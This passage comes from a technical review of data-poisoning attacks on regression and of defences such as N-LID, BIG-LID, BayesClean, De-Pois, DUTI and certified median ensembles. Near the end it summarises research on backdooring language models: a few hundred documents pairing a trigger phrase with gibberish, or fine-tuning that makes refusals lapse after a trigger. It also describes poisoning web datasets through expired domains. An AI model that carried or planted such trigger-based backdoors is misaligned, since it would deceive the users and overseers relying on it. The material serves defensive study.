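The high poisoning rates are harder to justify in general. The argument about sensors that share the same flaws is plausible for industrial monitoring, where an attacker could then use more samples with smaller errors. It is much less plausible for the warfarin data, where an attacker would have to control about 15 of the 59 contributors to reach a 25% poisoning rate.

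If all the compromised sensors come from one supplier, a defender who knows which device produced each sample could look for poisoning by fitting a separate model to each supplier's data and comparing the models. TRIM, Huber regression and Sever cannot use this information because they pool all the samples without tracking their source.

### False keys that fit better than real ones

Both attacks above need a substantial share of poisoned samples or a large tolerance for noise. Attacks on the learned indexes described earlier need neither. In these indexes, a regression line predicts each key's position and so approximates the cumulative distribution of the keys. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* gives an example with seven real keys: 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The most damaging key to add is 12. The table shows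 the line fitted to all eight keys.

| Key | Position | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| 11 | 2 | 2.83 | −0.83 |
| 12, false | 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 13 | 4 | 3.18 | 0.82 |
| 19 | 5 | 4.24 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 6 | 6.52 | −0.52 |
| 36 | 7 | 7.23 | −0.23 |
| 39 | 8 | 7.76 | 0.24 |

The MSE rises from 0.13 to 0.30, yet the false key has the smallest residual and a gradient of almost zero. TRIM would discard the real key 11. The error grows because 11, 12 and 13 are so close together that the positions increase faster there than the fitted line does. Adding 25 instead, in the middle of a gap, would have lowered the MSE to 0.07.

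The paper proves that the most damaging single false key always lies directly next to a real one. When the attacker adds several, each must be next to a real key or connect to one through an unbroken run of other false keys. The attacker in this model knows every real key and may add false ones only between the smallest and the largest, so a check for extreme values finds none of them.

The tenfold rise in MSE reported earlier, with 4 false keys for every 100 real ones, is a maximum and includes the errors on the false keys. The relative increase tended to be greatest where the real keys were spread almost evenly, because the line fitted them very well before the attack. Lookup time rose less, because the database searches outwards from the predicted position after a wrong prediction. With 20% false keys, a lookup took at most 1.6 times as long.

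The paper argues that Huber regression and RANSAC would struggle against such keys but does not test them. It also gives a quick way to calculate an upper limit on the MSE that a given number of false keys can cause. In 6,000 trials, this limit was at most 1.25 times the MSE caused by a known attack, and about 3% above it on average. However, the defender needs the original, untampered set of keys to calculate the limit.

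## Defences that assume nothing about the attack

Some defences do not require knowing the number of poisoned samples or the attack method. Instead, they make assumptions about what clean data look like. N-LID examines the distances between neighbouring samples, BayesClean relies on a model's estimate of the noise, and De-Pois and DUTI compare the training data with trusted data. An attacker may be able to exploit each of these assumptions.

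### N-LID: distances between neighbours

Weerasinghe and colleagues base N-LID on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a given sample. Doubling the radius multiplies a circle's area by 2² and a ball's volume by 2³. Likewise, if doubling the radius around a sample multiplies the number of samples inside by about 2^m, the data there fill about m dimensions.

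The estimate uses the sample's k nearest neighbours. If r_i is the distance to the i-th neighbour and r_max is the distance to the furthest of the k, then

LID(x) = −1 / [average of ln(r_i / r_max) over the k neighbours].

N-LID compares the sample with its surroundings:

N-LID(x) = (average LID of the k neighbours) / LID(x).

Altering a sample's features should move it away from the clean data and make its distances to its neighbours unusual. On the house-price data with 20% poisoned samples, poisoned samples tended to have a higher N-LID than clean ones, although the groups overlapped.

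The defence then gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1. It rescales the N-LID values so that the smallest becomes v = 0 and the largest v = 1, and sets the weight to

1 − √(2v − v²).

The regression multiplies each squared residual by this weight. Because the curve is convex, the weight falls quickly at first, to 0.56 at v = 0.1 and 0.13 at v = 0.5. Many clean samples therefore lose influence too. Weerasinghe and colleagues also tried a linear curve and a concave one, 1 − v², which protects clean samples better. (They print the linear weight as 1/v, but only 1 − v fits their description.) The convex weights gave the lowest error on four of the five datasets. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that these datasets are redundant enough that losing some clean samples does little harm.

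A second version of N-LID is not attack-agnostic, because it needs the distributions of N-LID values for poisoned and clean samples. It weights each sample by how much better its value fits the clean distribution than the poisoned one. To get the two distributions, a defender would have to simulate an attack, rely on past experience or ask an expert to label part of the data. Weerasinghe and colleagues treat this version as a baseline and acknowledge that it assumes a defender knows more than they would in practice.

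The table shows how each version changed the average MSE relative to an undefended model. The tests were the same as those in which the rows were shuffled before running TRIM, with boundary flipping first and inverse flipping second.

| Dataset | Convex weights, no knowledge of the attack | Both distributions known |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | −67% / −68% | −87% / −84% |
| Radio transmissions | +0.3% / −4% | −21% / −29% |
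| Loans | −12% / −9% | −8% / −5% |
| Electricity grid | −3% / −0.1% | −4% / −1% |
| Computer hardware | −76% / −77% | −81% / −72% |

The 87% reduction on house prices therefore came from the version that uses knowledge of what poisoned samples look like. The attack-unaware version had a lower error than TRIM in six of the ten tests. Its best results were on the computer hardware data, although TRIM did better there against boundary flipping and RANSAC did better there against inverse flipping. It hardly helped on the radio transmissions, but it didn't do the damage that TRIM did.

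N-LID is quick for moderately sized datasets because the defender calculates the distances only once. With no poisoned samples, its error was similar to that of the undefended model.

### Outliers with full weight

A sample has a high N-LID when its own LID is low compared with its neighbours'. An example with k = 4, in which the neighbours' LIDs average 1.7 in each case, shows which samples this applies to.

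| Sample | Distances to its four nearest neighbours | LID | N-LID | Convex weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Far from all others | 9, 9.3, 9.6, 10 | 18 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Almost a copy of another | 0.01, 2, 3, 4 | 0.57 | 2.9 | 0 |

The isolated sample has a very high LID because its neighbours are all about equally far away. Its N-LID is therefore the lowest of the three, so it gets full weight and the near-copy is penalised instead.

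A later paper from the same group, *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021), adds to this problem. It derives lower and upper bounds on the LID of a sample that an attacker has moved. The bounds, especially the lower one, tend to rise with the distance moved. The paper uses this to justify defences based on LID, but a higher LID lowers the N-LID ratio and so raises the sample's weight. The measurements on the house data show the opposite. This may be because the optimisation attack begins with copies of real samples, and a copy that moves only a little stays very close to its original. If so, N-LID's success depends on a feature of this particular attack.

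The argument for N-LID also assumes that the attacker changes the features, but Flip changes only the recorded value. Even if the distances include that value, it is only one of 275 coordinates in the house data.

The rescaling creates another weakness, because every weight depends on the largest N-LID in a set that may contain poisoned samples. Suppose the smallest N-LID is 0.8, an ordinary sample has 1, and the poisoned samples have 2.9, the largest value. The poisoned samples then get a weight of 0 and the ordinary one gets 0.57. If the attacker adds one sample with an N-LID of 50, the poisoned samples' weight rises to 0.71 and the ordinary one's to 0.91. An attacker can produce such a value by placing a sample extremely close to another one, because the new sample's LID then approaches zero.

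Weerasinghe and colleagues also assume that the defender has no clean data, but they chose the settings of the learning algorithms by cross-validation on a clean dataset. They also tuned the number of neighbours, k, between 10 and 99. A real defender would have to make these choices with poisoned data.

### BIG-LID: influence first, then distances

In 2021 the same group published a successor for nonlinear regression. Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, in *Closing the BIG-LID*, start from the observation that poisoned samples are usually too rare to show up clearly in the LID values of a whole dataset. BIG-LID therefore first narrows the search:

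1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Calculate how much a small change to each training sample would alter the error on a validation set, and select the samples with the largest effect, leaving out any already under suspicion.
3. Fit two bell curves to the logarithms of these samples' LIDs.
4. Add a sample to the list of suspects if it probably belongs to the curve with the higher LIDs.
5. Give all suspects the same low weight and retrain the model.
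6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times and return the retrained model with the lowest validation error.

Unlike N-LID, BIG-LID treats a high LID as a sign of possible poisoning, which is consistent with the group's theory. It would treat the isolated sample in the table above as suspect and the near-copy as clean.

Weerasinghe and colleagues tested BIG-LID on house prices, heart disease and the energy use of appliances, with an attack that limits how far each poisoned sample can move. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the undefended model's MSE rose by 24%, 29% and 7%, respectively. With BIG-LID, the increase stayed below 5% on the house and appliance data at rates of up to 6%. BIG-LID beat TRIM, Sever, DUTI, RANSAC and Huber regression in most tests. TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression usually did worse than no defence.

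After 80 rounds, just over half of the suspected samples were poisoned, and the rest were clean. Removing the suspected samples raised the error, so BIG-LID only reduces their weight.

The evaluation of BIG-LID also included an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to keep the LIDs of the poisoned samples low. This attack raised the MSE by less than 1% at a 10% poisoning rate. It failed because it adjusted the samples in small steps, treating their nearest neighbours as fixed at each step. An attacker could instead place poisoned samples in tight pairs, which lowers their LIDs directly. The attack by Koh and colleagues on classifiers had already clustered its samples to evade a distance filter. The adaptive test is therefore weak evidence that BIG-LID can withstand an informed attacker.

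In practice, BIG-LID needs trusted validation data, although the paper that introduced it says it makes no assumptions about the attacker or the dataset. The validation set determines both which samples BIG-LID examines and which model it returns. If an attacker has poisoned that set too, BIG-LID can select a distorted model, just as cross-validation can. The defender also has to choose the number of influential samples, the probability threshold, the number of rounds and the weight given to suspected samples, though these choices matter less than the validation set.

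### BayesClean: a band around the prediction

BayesClean, by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, starts with Bayesian linear regression. This method gives a range of plausible coefficients instead of a single set, so each prediction comes with a mean μ and a variance s². The variance has two parts:

s² = estimated noise + uncertainty about the coefficients.

The second part shrinks as the dataset grows, so adding samples could never widen the range of a prediction if the noise level were fixed in advance. BayesClean instead estimates the noise variance as roughly the average squared residual. If 80 clean samples have squared residuals averaging 1 and 20 poisoned samples have squared residuals of 9, the estimated variance is (80 + 180)/100 = 2.6, so s is about 1.6, compared with 1 for the clean samples alone.

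BayesClean accepts samples within 0.5s of the prediction, flags those between 0.5s and 1.5s for inspection, and rejects the rest, so the number of rejected samples depends on the data. If poisoned samples pull the model away from the clean ones, the clean samples' residuals grow, but the band that BayesClean accepts also widens.

A wider band also lets more poison through. The table shows this effect for the earlier noise-free example, with all the poisoned samples at the two ends of the feature range and at a distance D from the clean line. It leaves out the small uncertainty about the coefficients.

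| Poisoning rate | Residual of a poisoned sample | 0.5s | 1.5s | Clean samples within 0.5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.57D | 0.17D | 0.51D | 39% |
| 30% | 0.44D | 0.18D | 0.54D | 32% |
| 40% | 0.33D | 0.18D | 0.55D | 27% |

At 30%, every poisoned sample lies inside the outer limit, and only the inner limit excludes them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also rejected the flagged samples in their experiments, so the inner limit alone determined which samples were kept. This may be why BayesClean still removed the poisoned samples at 30% in their simulation, where TRIM failed. But it also discards most of the clean data. If the clean residuals follow a normal distribution, about 62% of them exceed 0.5s even without an attack.

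Rejecting all the poison may not repair the model when the data are noisy. In the earlier example with 800 clean samples around y = 2x, 200 poisoned samples at (2, 3) and (−2, −3) lowered the slope to 1.75. The poisoned residuals are 0.5 and the inner limit is 0.47, so BayesClean rejects all the poisoned samples. But it keeps only the clean samples near the wrong line, and refitting to them gives a slope of about 1.77. If the attacker instead places the poison at (2, 3.1) and (−2, −3.1), the undefended slope is 1.78 and the poisoned residuals are 0.45, just inside the limit. BayesClean then keeps all 200 poisoned samples and about 280 of the clean ones, and refitting lowers the slope to about 1.61.

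In this example, the poisoned samples also narrow the band slightly because they fit the model better than the clean ones do. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say only that poisoning can increase the variance.

### The results and the printed rule

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested BayesClean on the same four datasets and at the same poisoning rates, up to 45%, as their hard-to-detect attack. BayesClean helped more consistently across these rates than TRIM, Sever and Proda, and its benefit sometimes grew with the poisoning rate. At low rates, it performed about as well as the others when the attacker didn't try to hide. Above roughly 20% to 30%, it beat most of them, even when the attacker did try to hide. It was competitive in most tests on neural networks, although defences sometimes increased the error in those tests.

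The other defences rejected a fixed 40% of the data, so part of the difference may come from how much each method discarded. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also standardised every dataset with the mean and standard deviation of the clean training data, which a defender would not know. They leave the effect of standardising with statistics from poisoned data to future work.

The rule printed in the paper does not describe a band around the prediction. Both the main text and the pseudocode accept a sample if

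|y| ≤ |μ + 0.5s|,

whereas a band requires |y − μ| ≤ 0.5s. Suppose that s is 1. If the model predicts 2, the printed rule accepts every recorded value from −2.5 to 2.5, including some that are wrong by more than 4. If the model predicts −2, the rule accepts only values from −1.5 to 1.5, and so rejects a recorded value of exactly −2. This is probably a mistake in the notation, since the paper describes BayesClean as rejecting points outside an interval around the mean prediction. Anyone implementing the defence should use the second formula, which is also the basis of the calculations above.

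The defence uses the constants 0.5 and 1.5 instead of a poisoning rate. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues kept them the same for all datasets and rates, so their results are better evidence than if they had tuned the constants for each test. But because the constants are fixed and published, an attacker can use them to work out how close to the fitted line a poisoned sample must be.

### De-Pois: learning what clean data look like

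Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, describe their method as the first generic defence against data poisoning, for both classification and regression. It uses generative adversarial networks, which train two neural networks against each other. A generator produces artificial samples, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. De-Pois works as follows:

1. Train a generator on the trusted data to produce artificial samples. For regression, a LASSO model checks whether each sample's value fits its features.
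2. Add enough artificial samples to the trusted data to match the size of the original dataset.
3. Train a second pair of networks on this enlarged set and keep the discriminator, which gives higher scores to more realistic samples.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the enlarged set.
5. Reject any training sample that scores more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean.

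De-Pois's cut-off does not depend on the number of poisoned samples. If the artificial samples match clean data perfectly and the scores follow a normal distribution, De-Pois rejects about 2.5% of the clean samples.

For regression, Chen and colleagues tested the defence on house prices against the optimisation attack by Jagielski and colleagues. The table shows how well each defence separated clean from poisoned samples at a poison-to-clean ratio of 20%, with trusted data equal to 20% of the dataset. Recall is the share of the "positive" class that the defence identifies correctly. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of positive verdicts that are right. The last row gives calculated scores for a filter that keeps every sample, with clean samples as the positive class.

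| Defence | Accuracy | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Pois | 0.838 | 0.980 | 0.910 |
| TRIM | 0.768 | 0.861 | 0.885 |
| DUTI | 0.886 | 0.957 | 0.900 |
| Sever | 0.863 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Keep every sample | 0.833 | 1 | 0.909 |

De-Pois scores almost the same as no filter. Its three figures are consistent with each other only if clean samples are the positive class and make up about five-sixths of the data, as a 20% ratio of poisoned to clean samples implies. If so, De-Pois caught about one poisoned sample in eight. The figures for TRIM and DUTI do not fit these proportions, so comparisons between the rows are unreliable.

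Chen and colleagues report that, on regression, De-Pois did better than Sever and DUTI at poisoning ratios below 20%, and worse above. A filter that rejects very little would show a similar pattern, because its accuracy rises as poisoned samples become rarer. The classification results were stronger. Against a label-flipping attack, De-Pois had an accuracy of 0.929 at the same ratio, compared with 0.840 for Sever. The experiments therefore support the claim of a generic defence much better for classification than for regression. They also measure only detection, not the error of a regression model trained on the remaining data.

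The trusted data have to be plentiful and mostly clean. When Chen and colleagues reduced the trusted data from 5% of the dataset to 0.5%, accuracy and F1 score fell from about 90% to 70%, averaged over one regression and two classification tasks. Mixing poisoned samples into the trusted data lowered both by about 10% on average, and performance dropped quickly once more than 20% of the trusted data were poisoned.

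In the main experiment, the defender had trusted data on at least 200 houses. That may be enough to train a usable penalised regression model without the suspect data, but Chen and colleagues do not compare De-Pois with this simpler option.

### DUTI: the smallest correction that satisfies the trusted data

DUTI, short for "debugging using trusted items", needs far fewer trusted samples. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, designed it to find wrong recorded values, whether or not anyone planted them. It looks for the smallest set of changes to the recorded values that would make the trained model predict the trusted samples correctly. For regression, it changes each value y_i by an amount δ_i, trains the model on the changed values, and minimises the sum of three terms:

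- the model's average squared error on the trusted samples, with more weight for those the defender is surer of;
- its average squared error on the training samples, using the changed values;
- γ times the average absolute change |δ_i|.

The last term keeps most values unchanged, and the second helps identify the right ones to change. Suppose a model predicts the average of its training values, which are 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, and a trusted sample has the value 1. The average is 3.4, so the values must fall by 12 in total for the model to predict 1. DUTI could subtract 4 from each 5 or 6 from each 1. The total change is the same, but only the first option leaves training values that agree with the model. DUTI therefore flags the three 5s, even though they are the majority. Without the trusted sample, it would be impossible to tell which group was false.

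DUTI starts with the largest γ at which at least one value changes. It then halves γ repeatedly, flagging more samples each time, until it has flagged more than an expert is willing to check. The samples it flags first are the most suspicious. DUTI uses the number of samples the expert will check instead of the number poisoned. Getting this number wrong does less harm than giving TRIM the wrong poisoning rate, because DUTI does not delete anything by itself.

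Zhang and colleagues tested DUTI on regression only with artificial data. They drew 100 samples from a noisy sine curve with two peaks and corrupted 24 of them by turning the second peak upside down. They also supplied three trusted samples near one side of that peak. The first 25 samples that DUTI flagged covered the whole inverted peak, and the values it suggested followed the true curve closely. Two simpler methods, one ranking samples by their influence on the trusted predictions and the other by their distance from the trusted samples, flagged only samples near the trusted ones and missed half of the errors. TRIM would have difficulty here because the false values are consistent with one another.

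Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later tested DUTI against their hard-to-detect attack, with trusted samples equal to about 3% of the training set. DUTI performed well on three of the four datasets but poorly on Boston house prices. The defender had only eight trusted houses in that dataset, fewer than the number of coefficients in a linear model with 13 features.

DUTI needs a preset number of samples to reject or keep when it is used as an automatic filter, with no expert to check the samples it flags. In one such test, it had to reject a fixed 40% of the data. The BIG-LID experiments also used it without an expert, and trained the model on a set number of the least suspicious samples.

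Trusted samples help only where they reveal an error, and Zhang and colleagues note that even correct ones can fail to expose a systematic fault elsewhere in the data. An attacker who can guess which kinds of sample the defender verified could leave predictions for those unchanged and distort predictions for others, such as patients who take an unusual second drug. DUTI can also raise false alarms, because the prediction for a trusted sample may be wrong even when every recorded value is right. This can happen if the model is too simple or the training data hardly cover the region around that sample.

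### Is this information easier to get than a count?

An earlier method for correcting labels requires the exact number of errors, which Zhang and colleagues say is often unavailable. Chen and colleagues consider it feasible to collect a small amount of clean data from reliable sources, such as users with a good record. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say the number of samples to reject is impossible to estimate in practice, and point out that BayesClean needs no trusted data either.

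The case for relying on trusted data rather than a known number of corrupted records is strongest for DUTI. Someone can check three or 50 records against the original documents, but cannot count the false records in a dataset without checking all of them. The main De-Pois experiments need 20% trusted data, which is much harder to obtain.

Checking records to obtain trusted data can also provide an estimate of how many are corrupted. If a defender checks 200 randomly chosen records and finds 40 false ones, the poisoning rate is probably between 14% and 26%. The defender can use the 160 correct records as trusted data and could use the estimate to set the rate for TRIM. This works only if the checker can recognise a false record, which is difficult when each one is only slightly wrong. Trusted data from a separate source, such as one reliable hospital, do not provide this estimate and may not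 represent patients at other hospitals.

Neither BIG-LID nor any of the four defences has a proven bound on the error of the final regression model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues list BIG-LID among methods with provable guarantees, but the BIG-LID paper contains no such theorem. The bounds on LID concern the position of a single moved sample. Zhang and colleagues leave guarantees for DUTI to future work. Charikar and colleagues prove a guarantee for choosing among candidate answers with a few verified samples, but it applies only to their own algorithm, not to De-Pois or DUTI.

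## Certificates that report a number instead of requiring one

Most of the defences above require the number of poisoned samples as an input, or replace it with an assumption about what clean data look like. With a certificate, the defender instead makes a prediction and then calculates how many training samples would have to change before that prediction could leave a given range.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) provide such certificates for regression in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*. To their knowledge, these are the first certificates for individual regression predictions that assume neither a data distribution nor a particular type of model.

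### The median of many small models

Their simplest method works as follows:

1. Split the training data into T parts, where T is odd, using a fixed rule that depends only on the sample itself.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. For a new case, collect the T predictions and return their median.

Each sample belongs to exactly one part, so adding or deleting a sample changes at most one model. The certificate assumes that a single change lets the attacker move that model's prediction to any value.

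Suppose m of the T models predict at most some limit. The median is the middle prediction, so it stays within the limit as long as at least (T+1)/2 predictions do. Each changed model lowers m by at most one. The median is therefore safe for up to

m − (T+1)/2

changed models. With T = 101 and m = 90, this is 90 − 51 = 39.

A lower limit works the same way, and the certificate for a range is the smaller of the certificates for its two limits. If 90 of the 101 models predict a weekly dose of at most 40 mg and 80 predict at least 30 mg, the certificates are 39 changes for the upper limit and 29 for the lower. The attacker therefore needs at least 30 changes to push the median out of the range.

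If the rule for splitting the data depends only on each sample's contents, adding a row does not move the others. If the defender instead dealt out the rows in turn, one extra row at the top would move every later row to a different part and could change all the models. Under the content-based rule, an altered sample counts as one deletion and one addition, because its new contents may put it in a different part. A certificate of 39 therefore covers 39 added samples but only 19 altered ones.

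The method comes from classification, where an earlier defence called deep partition aggregation trains classifiers on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd noticed that regression reduces to the same problem once the defender has chosen a limit, because each prediction then falls into one of two classes, within the limit or above it. The median is within the limit exactly when most of the models' predictions are. Any certificate for a majority vote between two classes therefore also works for the median of a regression ensemble.

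### Reading the certificate on poisoned data

A defender usually has to calculate the certificate from data that may already be poisoned, but the proof still holds. If an attacker made at most 39 additions and deletions, undoing them also takes at most 39. So if the certificate on the present dataset is 39, the same procedure would also have given a prediction within the limit on the clean data.

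A high certificate is reassuring only if the defender has some reason to believe that the attacker made fewer changes than the certified number, because the certificate does not estimate how much of the data is poisoned. If an attacker has poisoned all 101 parts in the same way, the models may all agree on a wrong dose, and the certificate would still reach its maximum of 50.

### How many predictions get a useful certificate

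Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on five regression datasets. They counted a prediction as certified for R changes if it was guaranteed to stay close to the true value after any R additions and deletions. "Close" meant within 15% for house and diamond prices, 3°C for temperatures and three years for life expectancy. The table shows results for the simplest method with the largest number of parts they tried. The fourth column gives the share of predictions that were close when one model was trained on all the data.

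| Dataset | Training samples | Parts | One model, no certificate | Certified for 1 change | Certified for more changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in Ames | 2,600 | 251 | 90% | 63% | 37% for 40 |
| House prices in Austin | 12,000 | 701 | 71% | 44% | 25% for 80 |
| Diamond prices | 48,000 | 1,001 | 74% | 75% | 25% for 300 |
| Temperatures | 308,000 | 3,001 | 86% | 87% | 26% for 1,200 |
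| Life expectancy | 2,600 | 201 | 93% | 63% | 23% for 60 |

The larger numbers of changes are between 0.4% and 2.3% of the training data.

Splitting the data reduces accuracy only slightly on the diamonds and temperatures datasets, where each model still has about 50 or 100 samples. On the other three datasets, each model has only 10 to 17 samples, and far fewer predictions are close to the truth. Using fewer parts improves the predictions but makes the certificates smaller. With 25 parts on the Ames data, 82% of predictions withstand one change, but no prediction can withstand more than 12.

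### Getting more out of the same data

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried three ways of raising these numbers.

One is to let the models share data, so that each block goes to several models while each model still trains on the same amount. On the Ames data, with each model trained on a 25th of the samples, this raised the share of predictions certified for eight changes from 57% to 70%, but it took 425 models instead of 25. It made almost no difference on the temperature data. Working out the exact certificate also becomes NP-hard, because the defender must find the smallest set of blocks whose corruption would spoil enough models. Hammoudeh and Lowd gave a commercial solver up to 20 minutes for each calculation.

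Another is to drop the assumption that one change is enough to take over a model. If each of the 90 models within the limit in the earlier example could withstand any single change, the attacker would need two changes for each of 40 models, and the certificate would rise from 39 to 79. To check whether a model can withstand any single change, Hammoudeh and Lowd retrain it with each of its samples left out in turn. On the temperature data, this means training about 311,000 models instead of 3,001, and it raises the share of predictions certified for 1,200 changes from 26% to 55%.

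However, leaving samples out only tests deletions. The paper's best-known result, that up to half of the predictions are guaranteed at 1% corruption, combines both improvements, so it covers only deletions. A certificate against deletions still limits how much an attacker who only added samples can have changed the prediction, because deleting those samples restores the clean data. But the experiments calculated the certificates on clean data, so they do not show how many predictions would keep a certificate after an attacker had added 1% poisoned samples.

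The third method uses no ensemble. For each new case, it takes the nearest half or so of the training samples and predicts their median recorded value. An attacker has to outweigh a large share of those samples, so the certificates are very large, and they cover both additions and deletions. On the Ames data, about 30% of predictions are certified against changes to 4% of the dataset. But a median over half the dataset is a crude prediction, and only 24% of the method's temperature predictions were accurate to within 3°C, compared with 86% for an ordinary model.

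### What the defender no longer has to know

The certificate holds for any attack, including one by an attacker who knows the data, the models and the splitting rule. The defender does not need to know how many samples are poisoned, or to assume a linear relationship or well-behaved features. The models can be of any kind, as long as training on the same data always gives the same model.

Any step that uses the whole dataset can let one sample affect the models trained on every part. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not standardise the features for their ensembles, because one extreme sample would shift the overall mean and variance. By the same reasoning, a defender should not choose the models' settings by cross-validation on the suspect data.

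The defender still uses an expected poisoning rate to choose the number of parts. Hammoudeh and Lowd advise using the fewest parts that give enough protection at the highest rate the defender expects. A wrong guess does much less harm here than in TRIM. Guessing too low leaves the certificates too small to be reassuring, though still correct, and guessing too high makes the predictions less accurate than they could have been.

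The expected poisoning rate also limits how much data each model can have. Withstanding R changes requires at least 2R + 1 parts, so if R is a share s of the dataset, an average part contains fewer than 1/(2s) samples. However large the dataset is, this limit is 50 samples at 1%, 10 at 5% and 2.5 at 20%. The simplest method therefore cannot certify anything useful at the rates of 20% and more in the tests of TRIM and BayesClean.

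The defender must also choose an acceptable error in advance, though the sorted predictions make it easy to try several values. With 101 models, changing c of them can move the median no further than the predictions ranked 51 − c and 51 + c. If ten models change, the median stays between the 41st and 61st predictions.

Finally, each certificate applies to only one prediction. Unlike the theorems for robust regression, it does not bound the error of the coefficients or the average error over all patients. Certificates can also differ between patients, so one patient may have a certificate of 39 and the next a certificate of zero.

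### Why this does not contradict the impossibility results

When the poisoning rate is unknown, a defender often cannot give a short confidence interval for the true value, even with clean data. A certificate can still report a narrow range, because it bounds how far poisoning could have moved the prediction, not how far the prediction is from the truth.

Suppose that 20 patients in a dataset take a second drug that halves the dose they need, and the defender splits the data into 101 parts. At most 20 parts contain such a patient, so at least 81 models are trained without one and will predict roughly the ordinary dose. For a new patient on this drug, the median prediction is about twice the correct dose. This prediction is very stable, with a certificate of at least 81 − 51 = 30, but it was wrong before any attack.

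Even when the model is right on clean data, the certificate is conditional. The simplest example is estimating the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If each part contains one sample and each "model" just repeats it, the method returns the median of the data. The table shows how far an attacker can move that median in a large dataset by altering a given share of the samples.

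| Share of samples altered | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.52 |

The 0.13 in the second row equals the distance the interval extends from the median when Luo and Gao's defender assumes a rate of 5%. Without an upper limit on the rate, the defender does not know which row applies, and a confidence interval must allow for every possible row. A certificate can be reported without choosing a row, but someone still has to judge how many samples an attacker could have changed.

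### How many samples can an attacker change?

The average contributor to the warfarin dataset supplied about 1.7% of the data. A certificate against one contributor of that size would limit each model to 29 samples, and a certificate against two would limit it to 14. In the Ames data, 1.7% is 44 samples, and roughly a third of the predictions are certified for that many changes. So the certificates are marginally useful against one attacker when a few dozen institutions have pooled their data.

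Data from the web are much easier to tamper with. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied large image collections that consist only of web addresses and captions, so anyone training on them has to download the images. Some of the addresses use expired domain names, which an attacker can buy and use to serve different images. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of a collection often cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which has about 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images. A budget of $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.1% of COYO-700M.

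They also showed that such an attack could work. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images and kept the captions. A model trained on this copy misclassified the chosen image in 60% of their tests. Attacks meant to make a filter flag a harmless image as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had done this and found none. In one collection, a domain had changed hands and was serving different images, but these were only the new owner's advertisements. The obvious remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, so downloaders can reject any that have changed. Six of the ten datasets they originally examined have since adopted such checks.

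These amounts are smaller shares of the data than Hammoudeh and Lowd can certify, but withstanding 40,000 changes takes more than 80,000 models. Training that many is feasible for a small linear regression, but not for a large neural network.

### When a few samples are enough

An attacker may not need a noticeable share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

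The same pattern held when existing models were fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results do not carry over directly to regression. In the theorems for linear regression, which concern the overall fit, the error depends on the poisoned share, so a fixed number of poisoned samples does less harm as the dataset grows. But clean documents never contain a backdoor's trigger, so the model learns how to respond to it only from the poisoned documents, however much clean text there is. The same could happen in a regression dataset if an attacker targets a kind of patient that hardly appears in it. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that a company gives a model before release.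 In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

Single predictions of simple models can be just as fragile. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, calculate the smallest number of training labels that would have to change for a linear classifier to fit them all and give a chosen wrong answer for one test case. In a dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, relabelling two training images as 4s was enough for one 0 to be classified as a 4. Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so they also partition the data to find a lower limit, adding up the smallest number of changes needed for each part. Any classifier that fits the whole dataset must also fit every part, so the true number cannot be lower than this sum. Unlike the median method, this measures the fragility of an existing kind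 of model without replacing it with a sturdier one.

Whether a certified number is large enough therefore depends on what limits the attacker. If the attacker can corrupt only a fixed number of samples, such as 250, collecting more data helps, because the defender can split it into more parts of the same size and the certified numbers grow in proportion to the dataset. On the temperature data, two-thirds of the predictions already withstand 600 changes. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, as a supplier of sensors might, the number of poisoned samples grows at the same rate, so collecting more data doesn't help.

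### Counting contributors instead of samples

Someone who can submit one poisoned sample can often submit a thousand, so the number of poisoned samples may be a poor measure of the attacker's effort. The partition method can count contributors instead. If the defender puts all of a contributor's samples into the same part, a dishonest contributor can change only one model, however many samples they submit.

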